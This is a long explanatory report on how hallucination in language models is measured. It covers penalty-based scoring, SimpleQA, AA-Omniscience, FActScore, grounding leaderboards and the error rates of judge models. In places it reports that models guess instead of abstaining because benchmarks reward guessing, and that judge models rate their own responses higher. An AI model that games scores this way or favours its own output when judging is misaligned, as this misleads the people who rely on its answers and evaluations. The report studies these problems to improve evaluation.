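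This is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold and the penalty written into the question. India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have used negative marking, and hallucination researchers have studied such penalties too, but most earlier work on language models left the penalty out of the instructions. Models that often abstain then score better under a harsh penalty, and models that often guess score better under a mild one, so the ranking depends on a number missing from the prompt. When the prompt states the penalty, one model can adjust its answers to it and do best at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalties added to the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

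An evaluator can ask the same questions at several confidence thresholds, t, and compare the rates of right and wrong answers. A model with what the paper calls behavioral calibration should answer less often as t rises, and more than a fraction t of its answers should be right, but it doesn't have to state its confidence as a number. The thresholds in a test can be somewhat arbitrary, but someone who deploys a model should base t on the harm that errors and abstentions cause in practice.

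The scheme has gaps, most of which the paper acknowledges. It treats all errors equally, whether the model gets a date wrong by one day or invents a law. It fits questions with a single answer better than a biography, which may contain forty true claims and two false ones. It can't deal with questions the model misunderstands because the user left something out, and it doesn't stop an overconfident model from answering.

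### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers think that no training or scoring could eliminate hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give a proof for an imagined world where every possible input has one correct output. A model hallucinates in this world if, however long it trains, it gives the wrong output for at least one input.

The proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose we list all the models, including each model at every stage of its training, and list all the possible inputs. We then define the correct answer to the first input as anything except what the first model outputs, the correct answer to the second input as anything except what the second model outputs, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. A small change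 to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The proof is valid, but it reveals little about birthdays or refund rules. It constructs the correct answers to contradict the models, and does not show that any question people actually ask has this form. It also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else, although most people would not. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model that never hallucinates would be easy to build from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, if it said "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that errors are inevitable only for base models, which are pretrained but have had no post-training, because pretraining makes them calibrated. A model can also be wrong on infinitely many inputs but very rarely wrong in use, if people hardly ever enter those inputs. Another reply, *Hallucinations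 are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), makes the same distinction.

Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, return to the 2024 framework, which has no prompts and treats a statement as a fact if it can occur in the source of the training data. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Suppose that there are at most K facts, that |U| statements are missing from the training data, and that nothing in the data shows which of the missing statements are true. The chance that an innovating model gives some probability to a falsehood is then at least 1 − K/|U|, whether or not the model is calibrated. If the missing statements outnumber the facts by a thousand to one, that chance is at least 99.9%, and on average at least 99.9% of the model's new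 statements are false. Both figures hold whether the model spreads its probability over many missing statements or concentrates it on one.

The result is compatible with the database and the calculator. The database outputs nothing new except "I don't know". The calculator does produce new statements, but the result assumes that a model can't determine which unseen statements are true, and a program that has the rule for addition can get a new sum right. The assumption also fails for much of what people ask language models to do, such as translating a sentence they have just written. It holds fairly well for a stranger's birthday, where the only safe reply is to abstain.

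### What happens inside the model

To abstain at the right time, a model needs some internal sign that it is about to be wrong. The name-recognition circuit that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be one such sign, though a crude one.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of error in invented references. They had nine open models write 108,000 references on computer science topics from memory, then checked each author list, title, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) against a database and the web. When asked for fifteen references at a time, no model got the author list right in more than 14% of them. The best model got every field right in 8%. The models have between 8 and 32 billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about the largest models.

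The researchers then fed the finished references back into one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and recorded its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from these numbers whether a field, such as the author or year, was wrong. Given one correct and one incorrect example, the probes rated the incorrect one as more likely to be wrong 81% to 92% of the time, depending on the field. But a probe trained on one field was close to chance on another (46% to 59%), so a wrong author and a wrong year seem to leave different signs. The researchers also found a small set of neurons that produced more hallucinations when amplified and improved accuracy when suppressed.

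This suggests that the model has information about its errors that its references do not convey. The probes worked on references that the model had already written, so the result doesn't show that the information is available in time for the model to abstain. If each kind of fact has its own signs of error, a model that learns to abstain on birthdays may not learn to abstain on author names.

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it can state the relevant facts correctly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) count an answer as a hallucination if it violates a condition in the question. One example describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may pick Einstein because he is so strongly associated with the theory. Across 2,925 questions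 about pairs of similar scientists, models from four companies chose the wrong one between 2.5% and 37% of the time when answering with only a name. In many of these cases, the same model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own.

Models can make the same kind of error on everyday questions. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Google's Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to common associations in the training text, such as that between short distances and walking, but they tested only the models' answers, not the mechanism.

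The singleton rate can't predict such errors, because the facts are not missing. A penalty for wrong answers would prevent them only if the models were less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Hu and colleagues made the models choose between two options, so the error rates don't show whether the models would have abstained if allowed to.

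## Testing recall with short questions

The simplest hallucination test that lets a model decline to answer is a closed-book test. The evaluator asks short factual questions without giving the model a search tool or documents, accepts "I don't know" as a reply, and checks all other replies against an answer key. These tests are cheap to run, but their results are easy to misread. On AA-Omniscience, a current test of this kind, the leading model has a hallucination rate of about 57%, yet it answers only about 12% of the questions wrongly.

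### Running the test

Each question needs a single answer that won't change. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, set out rules for this when they built the SimpleQA test at OpenAI. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" is a bad question because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so the wording has to specify which city or which company. A question about a television character's partner has to name the season. The person who wrote each question also supplied a web page that supported the answer, and a second person answered the question independently. Wei and colleagues kept it only if the two answers matched.

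The evaluator then puts the questions to the model with its tools switched off, and tells it that it may decline to answer. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, instruct the model to give just the answer and to say clearly if it doesn't know. They also tell it that admitting this is better than getting the answer wrong.

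A judge model grades each reply by comparing it with a reference answer. Jackson and colleagues use four grades, which they illustrate with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

| Grade | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reply contains the key or is equivalent to it | 24.8 |
| Partially correct | The reply is accurate but at the wrong level of detail | 25 |
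| Incorrect | The reply contradicts the key or differs in meaning | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | The reply gives no answer | "I'm not certain of the exact value" |

Graders need rules for borderline replies, and those rules can conflict. Under the grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, "100.2 million" is correct when the answer key says "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the key says "28 million". A software version given as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" is incorrect.

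SimpleQA's judge model marks a wrong answer as incorrect even if the tested model adds that it isn't sure, whereas the annotators of *Halluscoring 2026* would have called it an ordinary error. An evaluator who wants to count only confident errors needs a separate grade for hedged ones. Reading some of the graded replies is also worthwhile. Wei and colleagues read 300 and disagreed with the judge model on two.

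The last step is to turn the counts into rates. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 30. Its error rate could be any of these:

- 10%, the share of all questions that it answers wrongly (10 of 100)
- 14%, the share of its answers that are wrong (10 of 70)
- 25%, the share of the questions it fails to get right on which it gives a wrong answer (10 of 40)

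The 10% also has a margin of error of about six percentage points with 100 questions, compared with about one point with 3,000.

### From common myths to obscure facts

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early test, has 817 questions about things that people often get wrong, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, possibly because they had learned the myths better.

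In TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would be perfectly truthful. They therefore also scored whether answers were informative. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative. Bang and colleagues wouldn't count a repeated myth as a hallucination, and TruthfulQA is better evidence about whether models copy human mistakes than about whether they make things up.

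SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts instead, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The question writers looked at four answers from OpenAI's own models and kept a question only if at least one was wrong. On the resulting 4,326 questions, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and 61% wrongly, and declined 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly and 36% wrongly, and declined 35%.

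Wei and colleagues summarised these results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of questions attempted. If c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number of questions not attempted, then

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0%, although GPT-4o made far more errors. Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score rewards any guess that is more likely right than wrong, but it also rewards some guesses that are more likely wrong. Each extra attempt adds 1 to the denominator, and a correct one adds 2 to the numerator, so a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. For GPT-4o, that means any guess with a chance above about 19%. A fixed penalty for each error avoids this problem.

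The same questions can measure calibration. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and all of them overstated it. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and found that more frequent answers were more often right. For o1-preview, then a new OpenAI model, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being correct. An evaluator can therefore learn something about a model's confidence without asking for it, but this requires running the test many times.

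SimpleQA soon became a standard test, but it had faults. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. About a third of all the answers were dates, and some reference answers were wrong or rested on sources that disagreed. The researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions. The largest cut removed 1,231 questions that shared a source page with another question.

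The grading also changed. The original judge model had marked an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle as incorrect because the answer key said 2,111,578. The new keys give an acceptable range for most quantities, usually about 1% either side, and still require an exact match for small counts. If a model lists several possible answers without committing to one, the judge marks the question as not attempted.

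Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, two leading models of 2025, were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted, with 56% of Gemini's answers correct and 54% of Claude's. But Gemini attempted 99% of the questions and Claude only 36%. Gemini therefore answered 55% of all the questions correctly and 44% wrongly, compared with 19% and 16% for Claude. Gemini ranked first by F-score and Claude seventh. That ranking is suitable for a quiz, but not for an airline that would rather pass a question to its staff than pay out on an invented rule.

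When Haas and colleagues let models use tools, the models scored nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified. The benchmark therefore measures what a model recalls and is of very little use for measuring how it performs with a search engine.

### Three numbers from one set of answers

AA-Omniscience uses questions from working life instead of trivia. It covers 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 writes questions from authoritative sources, then revises or discards any that are too easy or ambiguous. The first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions, and version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000.

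Artificial Analysis reports three numbers. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score in the 2025 paper is the Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100. An error subtracts one point, so answering raises the expected score if the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

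The hallucination rate is the easiest to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all its answers. Two imaginary models show how much this matters, and the last column gives approximate figures for a real one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Per 100 questions | Cautious model | Bold model | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 | 68 | 79 |
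| Incorrect | 2 | 22 | 12 |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 50 | 10 | 9 |
| Hallucination rate | 4% | 69% | 57% |
| Net score | 46 | 46 | 67 |
| Score if an error costs 9 points | 30 | −130 | −29 |

The cautious and bold models have the same net score. The bold model's hallucination rate is about 18 times as high, but it gives 11 times as many wrong answers. Only 22 of its 90 answers are wrong, or about 24%, so reading its 69% hallucination rate as the chance that an answer is wrong would greatly overstate that chance.

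A penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer suits a user who wants an answer only when the model is at least 90% sure, and it separates the two models sharply. The cautious model is right on 96% of the questions it answers, so it still scores above zero, while the bold one scores much lower than a program that always declines. The re-scoring is a little unfair to the bold model, since the AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't state a penalty.

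Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its maximum setting. The other figures in its column are calculated from these two. The net score is the accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Wrong answers therefore made up about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right, though the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the published figures are rounded. If it declined the rest, about 87% of its attempts were right, just short of the 90% standard.

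Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Buyers therefore have a real choice between a cautious model and a bold one.

Scores have risen quickly. When the test launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but most models do worse on version 1.1, so an easier test can't explain the rise.

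### How the numbers mislead

A model can get a low hallucination rate by knowing little and declining often. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest rate, at 26%. But its accuracy was only 16%, and it answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. On the current board, the third-lowest rate is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny compared with leading models and is unlikely to have reached that figure through knowledge.

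The net score has a milder version of this problem. A program that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth in 2025. Jackson and colleagues point out that no real model came close to this, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for an error instead of a full point.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to one in every hundred questions, all of which it had previously declined. Out of every hundred questions, it would then get 80 right and still get 12 wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the 12 wrong answers would be divided by the 20 questions it had not answered correctly, instead of 21. Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy a weight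 of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The model would therefore gain 0.1 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination, so its index score would fall slightly.

However, the unusual denominator has the advantage of making the rate less sensitive to easy questions. To make version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions, which no longer separate the leading models. Suppose an evaluator removes 40 questions that Claude Fable 5.2 answered correctly from the 100 in the table. The model's accuracy drops from 79% to 65% and its net score from 67 to 45, though the model hasn't changed, while its hallucination rate stays at 12 out of 21. Comparing accuracy or net scores over time therefore requires checking that the questions stayed the same.

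Artificial Analysis also replaced the 600 questions it had published with the first version, since developers could have trained on them, with a new public sample. At the launch of version 1.1, the average score across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its training data probably included them.

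The judge model has also changed, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash and then, in August 2026, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A small difference in strictness can matter a lot for models that rarely err. If a new judge re-marked one reply in a hundred from partially correct to incorrect, the cautious model's hallucination rate would rise from 4% to 6%. An evaluator who changes judges should therefore run both on the same replies and publish the difference.

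Errors in the answer key limit how high a model can score. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and the judge model marked 56 of the answers as incorrect. The researchers read these 56 and found that 15 were right and 13 were the third person's mistakes. The other 28 revealed faults in the questions, such as reputable sources that disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Because about 3% of the questions are faulty, even a model that knew every answer might score only 97%. For a model that errs on 2% of questions, faults in the key could account for a good part of the measured errors.

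Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0% to 58.4% as Haas and colleagues repaired the test by dealing with conflicting sources and adding ranges for numerical answers. It then fell to 55.6% when they dropped questions that all the leading models could answer.

That last step is the main reason none of these rates applies to ordinary use. Test designers keep questions that models get wrong, because easy questions don't separate good models from better ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test that began with questions of interest to many users, but its designers also kept only those that were still hard for models. A model will almost certainly make fewer errors on everyday questions, but a test made of hard ones can't show how many fewer.

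The best model also varied by subject. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. All the questions were in English, and many of the sources came from English-speaking countries. An airline would learn more from a few hundred questions about fares and refunds than from an overall ranking.

### Error rates on real conversations

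AI companies have records of what people ask their models, and OpenAI publishes some error rates based on them in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often a new model's response contained any error, and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are especially prone to hallucination, and expects error rates on them to be much higher than in normal use.

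The sample also leaves out the most convincing fabrications, because users can flag only the errors they notice. And it consists of questions that earlier models got wrong, so a new model that was just as unreliable but made its mistakes on different questions would look better on this test.

OpenAI's launch post for Astra also gave a hallucination rate, which changed twice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the rate was first listed as 4.2%, then as 2% a few hours later, and as 4.2% again by the next day. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was much lower than Sol's in every version, so the comparison seems fairly reliable, but the rate itself is less reliable. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around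 it and the run, and that variation is about as large as Astra's whole rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card doesn't give the number of test items.

An older chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, comes closer to ordinary use. It shows that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For o3, which OpenAI describes as its predecessor, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. The models could search the web, so the chart doesn't measure memory alone. All four models in the chart date from 2025 or earlier.

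Error rates from different system cards can't be read as a trend. Aigazine, a news site, reports that OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2 gave gpt-5-thinking a rate of about 1.1% for incorrect claims and 7.3% for responses with at least one major error, compared with 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If that secondhand report is right, gpt-5-thinking's rate of incorrect claims fell by three-quarters between the two cards, while its rate of responses with a major error rose by half. The prompts, the grading or the model itself must have changed. Only a comparison within one card, where both models are given the same test, shows whether the newer model is better.

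A company with its own users can avoid much of this trouble by having someone who knows the facts check a random sample of conversations, instead of waiting for complaints. If the airline checks 300 randomly chosen replies about refunds and finds no invented rules, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. At 100,000 conversations a year, that could still mean up to 1,000 invented rules.

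## Checking long answers claim by claim

The answer to a short question is right or wrong, but a long reply usually contains both true and false statements. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by ChatGPT. The average sentence contained 4.4 facts, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Most evaluators therefore split a long answer into atomic claims, each stating one checkable thing, and report the share that the evidence supports.

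### One biography, step by step

Suppose someone asks a model for a short biography of Mary I of England and gets this reply:

> Mary I became queen of England in July 1553 and reigned until her death in 1558. She was the daughter of Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon. When Henry had the marriage annulled, she lost her place in the succession, but Parliament later restored it. She married Philip of Spain in 1556. She was one of England's greatest monarchs.

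The evaluator first splits the reply into claims, usually with a language model. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "she" becomes "Mary I". One reasonable split gives eleven:

1. Mary I was queen of England.
2. Her reign began in July 1553.
3. She reigned until her death in 1558.
4. Her father was Henry VIII.
5. Her mother was Catherine of Aragon.
6. Henry had the marriage annulled.
7. Mary lost her place in the succession.
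8. Parliament later restored it.
9. Mary married Philip of Spain.
10. The wedding took place in 1556.
11. Mary was one of England's greatest monarchs.

The evaluator then drops claims that nobody could check, which removes claim 11, an opinion. For the other ten, the evaluator looks for evidence in a chosen source, such as Wikipedia or the open web, and a person or a judge model decides whether the evidence supports each claim. Claim 10 fails because the wedding was in 1554. Precision, the share of checked claims that the evidence supports, is 9 out of 10, or 90%.

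Suppose a second model replies only that Mary I was queen of England and a daughter of Henry VIII. Both claims are right, so its precision is 100%. It scores higher than the longer reply, even though it says too little for almost anyone who wanted a biography.

The evaluator can allow for this by also measuring coverage, or recall. One way is to list in advance the facts a good answer should include. For Mary, the list might include her title as queen, the dates of her reign, her father Henry VIII, her removal from the succession, her return to it, and her marriage to Philip.

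| | Short reply | Longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% (2 of 2) | 90% (9 of 10) |
| Coverage | 33% (2 of 6) | 100% (6 of 6) |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 50% | 95% |

Choosing the facts takes judgement, and someone has to write a list for every question. Without a list, an evaluator can still report how many claims the average reply contains and how often the model declines to answer, as Min and colleagues recommend. They estimated that the smallest versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open models, both had a precision of about 40%. But Alpaca's biographies contained about 17 facts each and Vicuna's about 46, so an Alpaca biography would have had roughly 7 supported facts and a Vicuna biography roughly 18.

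Even with both measures, checking claims separately can miss errors in how the facts fit together. If the biography had said that Parliament restored Mary's place before Henry annulled the marriage, each event would still be marked correct. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) makes this objection to most existing methods and notes that far more of them measure precision than recall.

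### FActScore and its successors

The procedure above largely follows FActScore, the method that Min and colleagues introduced. For a single reply,

f = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the reply

and a model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts that it answers. The formula gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong wedding date costs as much as a wrong country. It also assumes that support is never debatable and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, which is why the researchers chose them.

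Three systems were asked for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and annotators corrected it. Other annotators labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant, which cost about $4 per biography. For a tenth of the data, two people labelled each claim. They agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT's biographies, 90% for ChatGPT's and 88% for those of Perplexity, which searches the web.

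InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity 71.5%. These systems are long out of date, but two patterns in the results are still worth testing for. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. All three systems also made more errors later in a reply, which a test with one-line answers can't detect.

"Not supported" does not always mean false. The researchers examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims and found that ten weren't clear errors: five were subjective, one was irrelevant, one reflected a mistake in Wikipedia and three were the annotators' own mistakes. Another seven were marked unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention them. For example, the claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* was marked unsupported because neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other.

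Min and colleagues also automated the checking with a program that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a language model decide whether each claim is true. The best version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, but the version that was 0.4 points off for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for Perplexity. Even a program that matches the human score exactly can misjudge many claims, because wrongly accepting ten claims and wrongly rejecting ten others leaves the total unchanged. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source implementation of the method.

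SAFE (2024) extended the approach beyond Wikipedia and came with LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers on many topics. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE uses a language model to split an answer into facts, write web searches for each one and judge it from the results.

*ElementCheck* also describes three successors. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which matters when an answer mixes facts with advice or opinion. VeriFastScore trains a small model to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass. It is much faster, and its results correlate strongly with VeriScore's. FaStFact skips the search when the judge is already confident, and otherwise uses longer passages from the documents instead of search snippets.

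Snippets, the few lines that a search engine shows under each link, often leave out the detail needed to check a claim. A snippet might mention Mary's wedding at Winchester without the year. A judge given only that snippet can't confirm a claim that the wedding was in 1554 or refute a claim that it was in 1556, so it may mark the true claim as unsupported or let the false one through. For this reason, Fan and colleagues' judge for *HALLUHARD* reads the full text of sources.

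How a program splits the text also affects the score. If it had kept "Mary married Philip of Spain in 1556" as one claim, the longer biography's precision would be 8 out of 9, or 89%. Adding two trivial claims, such as "Mary I was a monarch" and "Henry VIII was a man", would instead raise precision from 90% to 92%. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks reports by deep research agents, judges whole sentences in context to avoid noise from bad splits. A sentence fails if any part of it does, so three of the biography's four factual sentences, or 75%, would pass. Precision scores are therefore comparable only if the same program split the texts.

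### Answers that must stay within a document

Finding evidence is simpler when the model must work from a supplied document, because the evaluator already has the source. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,719 prompts, about half of them private. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a human-written request, and an instruction to use only the document. The requests include summarizing, question answering and rewriting tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance.

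The judge gives one verdict on the whole response, which fails if even one claim that needs support lacks it. The longer biography of Mary would fail under this rule. Long answers are more likely to fail because they contain more claims. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a response with 30 claims passes only 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). A model can therefore have a grounding score of 55% when only about 2% of its claims are unsupported.

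A model could also pass by writing almost nothing. In one of the researchers' examples, the response to a request for the main reasons revenue fell is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This is faithful to the document but useless. The judges therefore also decide whether a response addresses the request, and a response fails if they all agree that it doesn't. This check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

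*The FACTS Leaderboard* later combined an updated version of this test with a closed-book test, a search test and a test of questions about images. The image test measures coverage directly. People list the essential facts for each question, and a response has to include them without contradicting the list, the image or common knowledge. One response about a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's signature as white text on the mural, when it was black text underneath.

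Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had nearly the same average in the four-part suite, but GPT-5 was well ahead in search and Gemini in recall from memory. Some models had much larger gaps between the parts, as these results from December 2025 show:

| Model | Average of four parts | Supplied document | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
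| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost twice as high as o3 when given a document, but only about half as high when answering from memory. Someone choosing between the two should look at the column that matches their task.

### Easy articles and hard ones

Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, runs a narrower test in which models only summarise. The August 2025 edition of its *Hallucination Leaderboard* used 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, and scored models on the 831 that none of them refused to summarise. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 1.4% at its high reasoning setting and 4.9% at its minimal one.

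By then, the test no longer separated strong models from weak ones. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, scored 1.3%, slightly better than GPT-5. Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone, had a rate of 3.7%, lower than Claude Opus 4.1's 4.2%.

In late 2025, Vectara replaced the set with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. About half are complex, such as a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all had hallucination rates above 10% on the new set. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, slightly above its 2.9% on the old set, where GPT-5's high setting had done better.

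Vectara found more hallucinations in summaries of longer and more complex articles, so the harder material probably explains much of the rise. It may not explain all of it, because Vectara also rewrote the prompt, which now forbids inference and limits summaries to a fifth of the article's length. The detector may have changed too, because DEV.co, a software company, lists a newer version for the current leaderboard. GPT-5 didn't become several times less reliable between the two tests, and neither figure is its general hallucination rate.

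The rate is the share of summaries with at least one detected hallucination, and it leaves out articles that the model did not summarise. Vectara publishes the share of articles summarised and the average summary length alongside the rate, but does not adjust the rate for either. A program that copied one sentence from each article would have a rate near zero, much like the two-fact biography of Mary.

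### How far to trust the judge

All of these scores depend on a judge that makes mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues measured how often three judge models were wrong by comparing them with human labels on about 400 responses. They tried seven prompts and kept the best for each judge. The last two columns of the table show the calculated rate of ungrounded responses each judge would report for a model whose true rate was 10% or 30%.

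| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly failed | Reported rate if the true rate is 10% | Reported rate if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 17% | 22% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 11% | 16% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 5% | 9% | 17% |

When the true rate of ungrounded responses is 10%, Gemini misses more than half of them. Its estimate of 9% is the closest of the three judges' only because it also flags enough grounded responses by mistake to nearly offset the misses. When the true rate is 30%, its estimate is little more than half that. All three judges also underestimate the 20-point difference between a model with a 10% rate and one with a 30% rate, putting it at 8 to 10 points.

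Overall accuracy can be high despite these failures. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 85% of responses, even though it accepted 94% of the ungrounded ones. Most of the responses were grounded, so a program that approved everything would have agreed with the labels about as often.

Newer judges are better, but still far from reliable. For the four-part suite, the FACTS team tested candidate judges on 320 other responses and chose GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 caught about 68% of the ungrounded responses and wrongly failed 27% of the grounded ones, while Gemini caught 49% and wrongly failed 17%. GPT-4o, with its earlier prompt, caught only about 29% of the ungrounded responses in this set, compared with 68% in the first. We therefore can't safely assume that a judge's error rates on one set of responses will hold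 on another.

An evaluator can correct for a judge's errors by having people label a sample of the actual responses. If the judge catches a share c of the bad ones and wrongly fails a share f of the good ones, then

true rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (c − f)

For GPT-4o in the table, (22 − 17) ÷ (68 − 17) gives about 10%. The correction becomes unstable when c and f are close, and it corrects only the total, leaving individual verdicts unchanged.

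Verdicts on individual claims matter when someone wants to fix an answer. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in factual passages and asked 14 models whether each text contained a hallucination. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored around 84%, and most others scored between 50% and 70%, on a scale where always answering "uncertain" would earn 50%. Almost all the models did worse at finding the wrong words and correcting them than at detecting that a text contained an error. Web search and longer reasoning helped only partly. Planted errors may differ from natural ones, so these figures are a rough guide to performance on real answers.

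Judges also tend to favour their own output. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. This didn't decide the main results, since GPT-4o passed 82% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's responses on the public prompts and only 72% of its own. But it could matter when scores are close. In the four-part suite, both judges also competed in the document test and finished second and third, less than a point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. A bias of about three points in one of the two judges would add about a point and a half to a model's score, enough to change that order.

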